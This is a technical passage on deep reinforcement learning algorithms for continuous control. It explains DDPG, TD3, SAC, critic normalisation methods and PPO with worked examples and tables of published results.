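We can check the formula on the plant x' = 1.1x + u with the policy u = −kx and k = 0.6, for which Q(x, u) = −1.29 × (1.1x + u)². At x = 1, the slope of Q with respect to u is −1.29 and the slope of u with respect to k is −1, so the first step contributes +1.29. The second step, at x = 0.5, contributes 0.29, and the sum over all steps is 1.665. Differentiating the policy's exact value with respect to k also gives 1.665. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 raises k to 0.767 and improves V(1) from −0.323 to −0.124.

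DDPG approximates this formula. It takes the slope from a learned critic, draws the states from the replay buffer instead of from the current policy's runs, and drops the weights γᵗ. The first approximation matters most, because training fits the critic's values at the actions in the buffer, but the actor uses only the critic's slope. The critic can be close to the right values at all those actions and still slope the wrong way between them.

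### One update cycle

DDPG repeats five steps.

1. Collect. The actor outputs μ(s), the program adds random noise, and the machine carries out the sum. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts slowly, so that a machine with inertia gets pushed the same way for several steps in a row.
2. Store. The transition (s, a, r, s') goes into the replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, the oldest transition drops out.
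3. Critic step. For each transition in a random batch, the target is y = r + γ·Q'(s', μ'(s')), where the primes mark target networks. One gradient step reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².
4. Actor step. For the same states, the program passes the current actor's action into the critic and changes φ along the average of ∇φ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s, a). The critic's parameters stay fixed, and the stored actions play no part.
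5. Target step. Every target parameter moves a small fraction τ of the way towards its online counterpart: θ' ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ'.

DQN copies the whole online network into its target network at intervals, whereas DDPG moves each target network a fraction τ of the way toward its online network at every update. With τ = 0.005, a target network halves its distance to a fixed online network in about 138 updates. Lillicrap and colleagues needed target copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic reliably. Without target networks, learning was very poor in many of their environments.

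DDPG used the same hyperparameters on more than 20 simulated tasks and learned good policies on many of them. Some runs beat a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics. But in a car-racing game, some runs learned to complete a circuit while others with the same settings failed to learn a sensible policy.

### How the actor climbs the critic's errors

Suppose that in some state the true Q-value is −a², and the actor already outputs the best action, a = 0. The critic outputs −a² + 0.6a, which is correct at a = 0 and has an average error of zero over actions from −1 to 1. Training moves the actor to a = 0.3, where the critic's output is highest. The critic outputs +0.09 there, but the true value is −0.09. If the error has the opposite sign, the actor moves to −0.3, and the critic is again 0.18 too high. The actor therefore turns an error that averages zero into an overestimate,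 as the maximum in DQN does, and also replaces the best action with a worse one.

The critic then bootstraps from the action the actor chose, so an excess of 0.18 at the next state adds about 0.18 to the target for the current one. If every state has the same error and γ = 0.99, the excess builds up to 17.8, although each action is only 0.09 worse than the best. New data correct this slowly because they replace only part of the target. When the machine carries out a = 0.3, the buffer receives the real reward and next state, but the rest of the target is still the critic's value for an action the actor picked because that value was high.

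Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved a version of this for small actor updates in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They compared the actual update with the one a perfect critic would have produced. If, on average, the learned critic does not undervalue the policy from the perfect critic's update, it either overvalues or correctly values the policy from the actual update.

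They also measured the bias in DDPG runs of a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. They averaged the critic's output over 10,000 states and compared it with the discounted return that the policy actually earned, averaged over 1,000 episodes started from states in the buffer. The critic's values were clearly too high on both tasks. In 2015, Lillicrap and colleagues had made a similar comparison after training and found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks but worse on harder ones, which is compatible with the later result.

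A further experiment on Hopper separates the actor's contribution to the problem from that of bootstrapping. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a critic with slow target networks, with faster ones and with none. When the policy was fixed, the estimates were more volatile without target networks but converged to similar values in every case. When the actor was also learning from the critic, the estimates with fast or no target networks diverged. On this task, bootstrapping from a neural network therefore led to divergence only when an actor was learning to exploit the critic's errors.

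### What TD3 changes

TD3 changes the loop in three places. The most important change is to train two critics and use the smaller value in the target:

y = r + γ · min[ Q₁'(s', a'), Q₂'(s', a') ].

Fujimoto and colleagues call the smaller-value rule clipped double Q-learning. They first tried the method from double DQN, in which the current actor chooses the action and the target critic scores it. The actor changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly the same, and the bias was about as large as DDPG's. They also tried training two actor-critic pairs, with each actor's actions scored by the other pair's critic. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because both critics learn from the same buffer and from each other's outputs. Clipped double Q-learning reduced it much further.

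If the second critic is tilted the opposite way from the first, it outputs −0.27 at a = 0.3. The target then uses −0.27 instead of +0.09, which is below the true value of −0.09. If both critics tilt the same way, the smaller value is still +0.09, so the rule has no effect. The rule removes overestimates that the two critics don't share, but it introduces underestimates. These do less harm because the actor moves away from actions with low values, so the low values rarely enter later targets. The rule also lowers the target wherever the critics disagree, which steers the actor towards states whose values they have learned well. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smaller value is on average 0.56 too low.

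TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic more updates to reduce its error before the actor changes again. A longer delay would help the critic further, but with one critic update per environment step, the actor would then get too few updates.

The last change adds noise to the target action, so the action becomes a' = μ'(s') + ε, where ε is normal with standard deviation 0.2, clipped to ±0.5. Suppose the critic has a false spike of height 10 and width 0.1, centred on the actor's action. About 20% of the noisy actions hit the spike, so the average excess in the target is about 2, instead of 10 without noise. The critic learns a value averaged over nearby actions, which also favours actions that remain good when the machine executes them inexactly.

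Fujimoto and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time. The table gives the mean return over the last ten evaluations, with ten runs of a million steps per variant.

| Variant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the smaller-value rule | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
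| Without smoothed target actions | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| DDPG with TD3's networks and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| DDPG from OpenAI's Baselines code | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

The smaller-value rule accounts for nearly all of the gain on Ant and much of it on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, most of the improvement came from retuning the networks and settings, and adding only the smaller-value rule to the retuned DDPG lowered its return from 8,401 to 6,470. The evidence for the other two changes is weaker. Both helped on Hopper, but elsewhere the differences are a few hundred points, while the best returns of TD3's ten runs had a standard deviation of about 860 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Ant.

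### SAC's objective and target

SAC replaces the single action with a probability distribution and rewards the policy for staying random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximise

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where π is the policy and H is its entropy, the average of −log π(a|s). Entropy is high when the policy spreads its actions widely. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth, and at α = 0 the usual objective returns.

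The critic has to count future entropy as well as future reward, so the target gains a term:

y = r + γ · ( min[ Q₁'(s', a'), Q₂'(s', a') ] − α · log π(a'|s') ), with a' drawn from the current policy.

The smaller-value rule comes from TD3. SAC has no target copy of the actor and adds no separate smoothing noise, since a' is already random.

For example, suppose a transition has reward 1 and γ = 0.99, and the two target critics output 12.0 and 10.5 at the next action. DDPG, using only the first critic, would compute a target of 1 + 0.99 × 12.0 = 12.88. TD3 uses the smaller value and gets 1 + 0.99 × 10.5 = 11.395. For SAC with temperature 0.2 and log-probability −1.5, the entropy term adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the smaller value, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.8 = 11.692. Because SAC's critic values include this entropy bonus, they would look like overestimates when compared directly with evaluation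 returns, even if the critic were perfect.

The actor step minimises the average of α · log π(a|s) − min[ Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ]. If the actor could represent any distribution, the best one would have a density proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so the policy would vary its actions most where the critic's estimate changes little with the action. For a Q-function like the plant's, −1.29 × (1.1x + u)², and a temperature of 0.2, this is a normal distribution centred on the best push with a standard deviation of 0.28. At a temperature of 0.02, the standard deviation falls to 0.09.

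SAC computes each random action as a fixed function of the actor network's outputs, a mean and a spread, and a separately drawn noise value. A small change in the mean or spread then changes the action by a known amount, so the critic's gradient can pass through the action to the actor by the chain rule, as in DDPG.

### The squashed Gaussian and its correction

A normal distribution has no limits, but a motor does. SAC therefore draws a raw value z from a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation the actor outputs, and applies a = tanh(z), which lies between −1 and 1. The squashing also changes the probability density. For D motors,

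log π(a|s) = log N(z) − Σᵢ log(1 − tanh²(zᵢ)), summed over i = 1 to D,

where N is the density of the raw value. For one motor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the draw z = 1 has a log-density of −0.226. Near z = 1, tanh compresses lengths to 42% of their size, so the density of the action is 1/0.42 times as high and its log is +0.642. A density can exceed 1, so a positive value is no mistake, and in the target above it would turn the entropy bonus into a small penalty, giving 11.268.

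An implementation that omits the correction computes the entropy of z instead of the entropy of the action. With a standard deviation of 5, z is spread widely, but tanh maps most draws almost exactly to −1 or 1. The program would therefore compute a high entropy for a policy that mostly alternates between full force in the two directions.

Squashing causes problems even with the correction. At z = 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so only 1% of the critic's gradient reaches the actor's mean. At z = 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1, so the formula takes the logarithm of zero. *FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent form 2 × (log 2 − z − log(1 + e^(−2z))), which gives −18.6 at z = 10.

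### The automatic temperature

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α, and rewards also grow during training as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore fix a target for the average entropy and let training adjust α by reducing

J(α) = E[ −α · log π(a|s) − α · H̄ ],

where H̄ is the target. The slope of J is the current entropy minus the target. When the policy is more random than the target requires, α falls and reward counts for more, and when the policy becomes too predictable, α rises.

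The default entropy target is −1 per motor, so −6 for HalfCheetah. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09, almost the same as TD3's exploration noise of 0.1. TD3 adds equal noise in every state, whereas SAC has to meet its target only on average, so it can be nearly deterministic in a state where precision matters. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean action.

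On simulated tasks, with five runs per method, SAC did about as well as the alternatives on easy tasks and clearly better on hard ones. DDPG made no progress on Ant or on two versions of Humanoid. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking of TD3 and SAC, with TD3 scoring 4,372 on Ant and SAC scoring 655. They had tested an earlier version of SAC that didn't take the smaller of two value estimates, and had run one update per step instead of the recommended four. They acknowledged that this probably explained part of the difference from SAC's published results.

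SAC was also efficient enough to train on hardware. A small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps, without a simulator. Although it had trained only on flat ground, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy term for this robustness. That is plausible, because the policy had practised recovering from its own random actions. However, they did not train a policy without the entropy term on the same robot, so it is unclear which part of the method was responsible.

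### Normalisation and the removal of target networks

A target network stabilises the critic but slows its learning, because new information reaches the training targets only through a slowly updated copy of the network. Normalisation can also stabilise the critic. Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature to mean 0 and variance 1 across the training batch, while layer normalisation rescales the features of one example relative to each other.

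The original DDPG used batch normalisation, but applied it in the critic only to the layers before the action input. Most later implementations dropped it. In *CrossNorm*, Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) traced the difficulty with batch normalisation to the critic receiving actions from two sources. In Q(s, a) the action comes from the buffer, and in Q(s', μ(s')) it comes from the current actor. If the network normalises the two batches separately, it subtracts different averages on the two sides of the Bellman equation. They therefore normalised both batches with a shared average.

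The two-state example from the section on DQN shows why this can stop divergence. State A leads to B, the estimates are w and 2w, and each update multiplied w by 1.08. The features of the two states are 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. Subtracting it leaves −0.5 and +0.5, so the estimates become −0.5w and 0.5w. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is now

w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5w + 0.5w) × (−0.5) = 0.9525w,

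and w shrinks towards the correct value of 0. If the average came from state A alone, A's feature would be 0 and w would never change. Bhatt and colleagues found the same pattern in a classic example of divergence and in a critic for Walker2d of which they trained only the last layer. Averages that included both kinds of features led to convergence, whereas averages from the buffer's side alone lay close to the unstable region.

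The results were less uniform with complete agents. DDPG without target networks failed on all four MuJoCo tasks tested. Adding the shared average made it stable and better than ordinary DDPG on all four, over ten runs each. TD3 did not improve consistently until the average was weighted heavily towards the buffer's actions and smoothed over many batches. Layer normalisation also made DDPG trainable without target networks, which suggests that batch normalisation isn't the only way to do so.

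CrossQ applies the idea to SAC. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025), a paper on tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, describes how CrossQ removes the target networks, widens the critic and puts both batches through it together so that they share their statistics. In *CrossQ*, Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues (2024) compared the method with REDQ and DroQ, which make 20 critic updates for every environment step. CrossQ makes only one, but it matched or exceeded their performance on the MuJoCo tasks for the same number of environment steps. It needed no special measures against overestimation, which is good evidence that those measures had partly been correcting for an unstable network.

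That result did not carry over smoothly to the DeepMind Control Suite. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), two of whom had worked on CrossQ, found in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* that the algorithm learned some of the suite's tasks reliably but was unstable or slow on others. Poor runs often had large, fluctuating errors in the Q-values. The critic's weights also grew much more than SAC's, and grew even more with extra updates per step.

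Growing weights are a particular problem in a normalised network. If the weights of a normalised layer double, its output stays the same because normalisation divides the factor out, but the gradient halves. Under plain gradient descent, each update then changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. As the weights keep growing, the critic gradually stops learning, even with a constant learning rate.

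Palenicek and colleagues therefore kept the size of the weights constant and let the last layer set the scale of the output. On 15 tasks with ten runs each, performance now improved steadily as they increased the number of updates per step from one to two, five and ten. Because the underlying algorithm stayed the same, this is relatively direct evidence that fixing the size of the weights helps, though the link between Q-value errors and poor runs is only a correlation.

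### Larger critics and distributional values

BRO, short for "bigger, regularised, optimistic", is a 2024 method from Michal Nauman and colleagues. It uses a much larger critic with layer normalisation, averages its critics' values where TD3 would take the smaller one, and periodically resets the networks and retrains them from the buffer. The resets counter a tendency to overfit the earliest data, but each one causes a temporary drop in performance. CrossQ with constant weight sizes and ten updates per step was competitive with BRO overall and matched or beat it on most of the hardest humanoid and dog tasks, without resets. It did worse on Hopper Hop and Pendulum Swingup. Palenicek and colleagues took BRO's curves from its published training data instead of rerunning it, so small differences between the two mean little.

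SimbaV2 (2025) rescales the features and weight vectors to a fixed length, and rescales the rewards to keep the critic's targets in a fixed range. The CrossQ experiment supports limiting the weights, although it used a different network. It doesn't test the rest of SimbaV2's design, and comparing complete methods can't isolate the effect of each part.

BRO and SimbaV2 also have distributional critics, which predict how the return varies instead of only its average. BRO predicts quantiles, and SimbaV2 predicts probabilities for a fixed set of return values. A simpler version outputs a mean Q and a standard deviation σ and minimises

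(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ.

The slope with respect to Q is the error divided by σ². For an error of 2, the slope is 2 when σ = 1 but only 0.125 when σ = 4. Targets therefore move the mean less in states where returns vary widely, so a few extreme targets do less damage, although the actor still follows only the gradient of the mean.

FastDSAC, a method for training on many simulated robots at once, combines such a critic with a limit on SAC's target actions. A normal draw lies more than three standard deviations from the mean in about 0.27% of cases. For each motor, that is less than one action in a batch of 256 but about 22 in a batch of 8,192, and the critic may never have learned a sensible value for any of them. Lu and colleagues keep every target action within a distance c of the mean by using

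a' = m + c · tanh(z − m),

where m is the actor's mean and z the raw draw, and they correct the log-probability to match. This resembles TD3's cut-off at ±0.5, except that it bends the outer part of the distribution inwards instead of cutting it off.

On four simulated humanoid walking tasks, FastDSAC had the highest final return of the five methods that Lu and colleagues compared, with three runs each. DSAC-T, an earlier method that also has a Gaussian critic, learned stably but more slowly and finished lower, so the Gaussian critic alone doesn't explain FastDSAC's lead. The other main difference is the limit on target actions, but three runs are a small sample for judging its effect.

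### Actors that stop at the wrong peak

All these changes make the critic more accurate, but an actor that follows the critic's slope can fail even when the critic is perfect. Suppose Q has a peak of 5 at a = −0.6, a peak of 8 at a = 0.7 and a valley between them at a = 0.1. If the actor outputs −0.2, Q rises to the left, so the updates move the output to −0.6. The slope there is zero, so the deterministic policy gradient can't move the actor toward the better action at 0.7. The noise that TD3 adds during collection, with a standard deviation of 0.1, will almost never carry an action across the valley. Even if the buffer contains such an action, the actor step doesn't use it.

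Korkmaz and colleagues identify this as a main weakness of DDPG and TD3, especially when safety limits rule out some actions. In their restricted tasks, the true Q-value is also flat outside the permitted spheres, so an actor can get stuck where there is no peak, or follow a slope that comes only from the critic's error.

SAC's random actions help somewhat because the actor step averages the slope over a range of actions. If the policy is wide enough to reach the far side of the valley, some draws pull it towards the higher peak. This effect disappears as the temperature falls and the policy narrows. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that an entropy objective lets a policy keep several equally good actions available. This is true of the ideal density exp(Q/α), but a single squashed Gaussian can't represent two separate peaks inside the action range, and the actor's loss favours covering one peak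 well over spreading across the valley. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the method also works with more flexible distributions.

Another approach is to train more than one actor. Jain and colleagues extended TD3 with a series of actors trained to find different peaks in the critic's value estimates. Korkmaz and colleagues, including Jain, object that the extra networks need more computation and delay each decision, which matters on a robot that must act many times a second. They also doubt that such actors can represent every complicated set of good actions.

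## Training with PPO

DDPG, TD3 and SAC improve the actor by following the slope of the critic's output with respect to the action, so errors in that slope cause errors in behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, trains the policy without that slope. It samples actions from the policy's distribution and makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were higher than the critic predicted.

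### The policy gradient and the baseline

Let φ again stand for the actor's parameters. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the plant's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the plant's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain φ. Rewards earned before an action can't depend on it, so they drop out as well. What remains is the policy gradient:

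∇φ E[return] = E[ Σₜ ∇φ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ],

where Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onwards. The learner only needs the actions it took, their probabilities and the rewards. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of log π with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². If σ = 0.5 and the action was 0.2 above the mean, the slope is 0.8, and a positive weight moves the mean up towards that action.

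This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy pushes left or right with equal probability, and its one parameter is the log-odds of pushing right. The slope of log π is then +0.5 for a push to the right and −0.5 for a push to the left. If the return is 12 for pushing right and 10 for pushing left, a single sample gives either 0.5 × 12 = +6 or −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average is the correct value, +0.5, but half of the samples have the wrong sign.

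Subtracting 11 from both returns gives 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and −0.5 × (−1) = +0.5, so here the noise disappears and the average stays the same. The subtracted number is called a baseline. Any baseline b(s) that depends on the state and not on the action leaves the average unchanged, because

E[ ∇φ log π(a|s) · b(s) ] = b(s) · ∇φ ∫ π(a|s) da = b(s) · ∇φ 1 = 0.

The usual baseline is the critic's estimate of V(s), which turns the weight into an estimate of the advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

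### A2C

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is the simplest on-policy method that puts this into practice. It is the synchronous form of A3C, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced. A replay buffer keeps training data varied but restricts the learner to off-policy methods, so A3C instead runs several copies of the environment in parallel. Each copy's learner computes gradients from its own experience and applies them to the shared network without waiting for the others. A2C waits for every copy to finish and combines their experience in one update.

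In A2C, every copy runs the current policy for five steps. To estimate the advantage A, the program adds the discounted rewards to the critic's value for the final state, then subtracts the critic's value for the starting state. One gradient step changes the actor along ∇φ log π(a|s) · A and moves the critic towards the observed returns. The program then discards the data, because the update has changed the policy that produced them. With eight copies, a million environment steps provide only 25,000 gradient steps.

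### Generalised advantage estimation

An advantage estimate can rely mostly on observed rewards or mostly on the critic. Observed rewards are noisy because they also reflect every later action. The critic's values are less noisy, but their errors bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the worse problem, since even unlimited data can't average it out.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) interpolates between the two. It starts from the one-step error of the critic,

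δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and adds up later errors with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Take an episode that ends after three steps, with a reward of 1 at each step, critic values of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The first error is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.485, and the product γλ is 0.9405. The program works backwards from the last step:

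| Step | Critic's value | δ | Advantage | New target for the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 + 0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.99 − 1.5 = 0.490 | 0.490 + 0.9405 × 0 = 0.490 | 1.990 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.485 | 0.485 + 0.9405 × 0.490 = 0.946 | 2.946 |

The target in the last column is the advantage plus the old value. With λ = 0, the first advantage would be 0.485, which relies entirely on the critic's value for the second state. With λ = 1, it would be 0.970, which is the observed discounted return of 2.970 minus 2.0. If a time limit had stopped the episode and the critic valued the next state at 1.0, the last error would be 0.99 instead of 0, and the first advantage would rise to 1.822.

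Lowering either γ or λ reduces noise but adds bias. With λ < 1, the bias arises only where the critic is wrong, whereas γ < 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic because it gives distant rewards less weight. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They used GAE to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots with up to 10 actuators to run. The two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

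### TRPO's limit on policy change

It would save data to take many gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the actions in the batch come from an old policy. The learner can correct for this with the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

which gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. Training then maximises the average of ρ·A, known as the surrogate objective. The ratio corrects the choice of actions but not the choice of states. If the new policy takes the robot somewhere else, the batch contains no data from there. The surrogate therefore has the right slope at the old policy and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

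In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a bound limits how misleading the surrogate can be. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_old/π_new) over the old policy's actions and is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

return of new policy ≥ surrogate − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

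Here the surrogate includes the old policy's return, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. Maximising the right-hand side would guarantee that the return never falls. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 would incur a penalty of 396, and updates would be tiny.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence over the visited states below a constant δ. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the divergence is (change in mean)²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.01, the mean can move by about 0.07 per update. The guarantee no longer applies, because TRPO limits the average instead of the maximum and uses a δ found by experiment. Each update also requires solving a constrained problem with second-order information, so TRPO is more complicated and needs more computation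 than ordinary gradient descent.

### The clipped ratio

PPO changes the objective instead, so that an ordinary optimiser can handle it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min[ ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

where clip cuts the ratio off at the ends of the range and ε now denotes the clip range. They suggested ε = 0.2, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as common values. With ε = 0.2, there are four ways for a sample to lie outside the range:

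| Ratio | Advantage | ρ·A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the ratio |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

At ratio 1.5 and advantage +2, the minimum is the constant 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so a small change in the policy doesn't affect it and the gradient is zero. The good action is already 50% more likely than before, and the sample doesn't raise its probability further. At the same ratio with advantage −2, a bad action has become more likely, so the gradient is nonzero and lowers its probability.

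Without the minimum, leaving only the clipped term, the second and third rows would also have no gradient, so a sample that other updates had pushed the wrong way could not pull the policy back. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found it performed extremely badly.

On the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show that PPO with one gradient step on the whole batch has the same gradient as A2C. When the other settings also matched, including the optimiser, the five-step runs and λ = 1, the two programs produced the same network after 3,000 steps on CartPole, a small balancing task. Comparisons between A2C and PPO therefore compare two groups of settings for one algorithm.

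### The whole training loop

For continuous actions, the actor outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each motor. The standard deviations are often separate parameters that don't depend on the state. In their MuJoCo experiments, Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units and a separate network for the critic. One iteration of PPO has four stages:

1. Collect. One or more simulators run the current policy for T steps. The program stores each observation, action, reward and critic value, together with the log-probability of the action.
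2. Estimate. The program computes the advantages with GAE and sets each critic target to the advantage plus the stored value. Most implementations then rescale the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Optimise. The program shuffles the transitions, splits them into minibatches and takes one gradient step per minibatch. It makes several such passes, called epochs, over the same data.
4. Discard. The updated policy becomes the old policy, and collection starts again with an empty store.

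The loss for each minibatch is

−(clipped objective) + c₁ · (V(s) − target)² − c₂ · entropy.

The second term of the PPO objective trains the critic. The entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early in training, although Schulman and colleagues left it out on the MuJoCo tasks.

The original PPO experiments on continuous control used T = 2,048 steps per iteration, ten epochs, minibatches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0003. That gives 320 gradient steps per iteration and about 156,000 in a run of a million environment steps. PPO uses each transition in exactly ten updates. A SAC run with batches of 256 and one update per environment step draws each transition 256 times on average, which is one reason off-policy methods need less data. More epochs would extract more from each batch, but the data would become increasingly off-policy, and many repeated updates can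 reduce a network's ability to learn later.

The basic PPO recipe has changed little. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) lists a PPO baseline for a simulated humanoid with the same γ and λ as in 2017. The baseline collects 32 steps from each of 2,048 simulators, or 65,536 transitions, per iteration and has a target KL divergence of 0.01 per update.

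The density of an action is the product of the densities for each motor, so the ratio is also a product. If each of six motors makes its part of an action 5% more likely, the ratio is 1.05⁶ = 1.34, which is outside the clip range. The ratio also depends on the policy's standard deviation, σ. Suppose an action lies one standard deviation above the old mean, and the mean moves 0.05 towards it. The ratio becomes 1.10 if σ = 0.5 but 1.45 if σ = 0.1. As σ shrinks during training, the same clip range therefore allows smaller changes in the commanded torque.

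### Why the ratio leaves its range

Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the ratio has moved too far. It doesn't pull the ratio back, and it can't prevent a single large step from overshooting. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first step on each batch is unclipped, so its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective.

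Later steps can push a clipped ratio further out because all samples share the same network. If two similar states call for similar changes, the gradient from one also changes the action probabilities in the other. The optimiser's momentum adds to this by continuing to move the parameters in the direction of earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues checked more than a million samples on benchmark tasks. The gradient of the whole objective was still pushing a clipped ratio outwards in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the clipping range ended at 1.2.

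Keeping the ratio within the clipping range does not guarantee a small policy change, because PPO computes the ratio only for the actions in the batch. Suppose the old policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the batch contains the action 1. A new policy with mean 0.763 and standard deviation 0.1 has almost the same density at that action, so the ratio is about 1. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies is 76, thousands of times what TRPO would allow. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the ratio stays within the range. Training would rarely produce such an extreme change, since other actions from nearby states would counteract it.

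On Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clipping range, but the mean KL divergence remained comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07. These agents had well-chosen settings, and a higher learning rate could have given a different result. Many implementations therefore monitor the KL divergence and stop the epochs early when it becomes too large.

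Schulman and colleagues described the clipped objective as a pessimistic lower bound, but it bounds the surrogate, not the return. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) states that maximising it does not in general guarantee an improvement, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is not a safety guarantee. An engineer who needs to limit how much a controller changes between updates has to measure that change.

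### Clipping against implementation details

The original experiments appeared to strongly favor clipping. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant with three seeds on seven MuJoCo tasks, for a million steps per run, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on HalfCheetah. In a separate comparison, PPO outperformed TRPO, A2C and other earlier methods on almost all the tasks.

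Engstrom and colleagues questioned whether PPO's results came from the clip. OpenAI's PPO code also contained nine changes that were missing from its TRPO code and that the PPO paper barely described, if at all. These included reward scaling, observation normalisation, a particular weight initialisation and a learning rate that falls during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of the changes on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds and a search over learning rates. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate each made a clear difference.

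They then compared both algorithms with and without the extra changes, using at least 80 agents for each average. The table gives mean returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the changes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO without them | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
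| TRPO with the changes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| PPO with tuned changes but no clipping | 2,867 [2,701–3,024] | 2,371 [2,316–2,424] | 831 [798–869] |

The changes helped both algorithms on all three tasks. On Hopper they added 371 points to PPO and 423 to TRPO, while switching algorithms changed the score by less than 100. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' main claim that the details often matter more than the algorithm. Their further claim that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect is too strong, because with the changes in place, TRPO scored 224 points higher than PPO on Humanoid and 242 lower on Walker2d.

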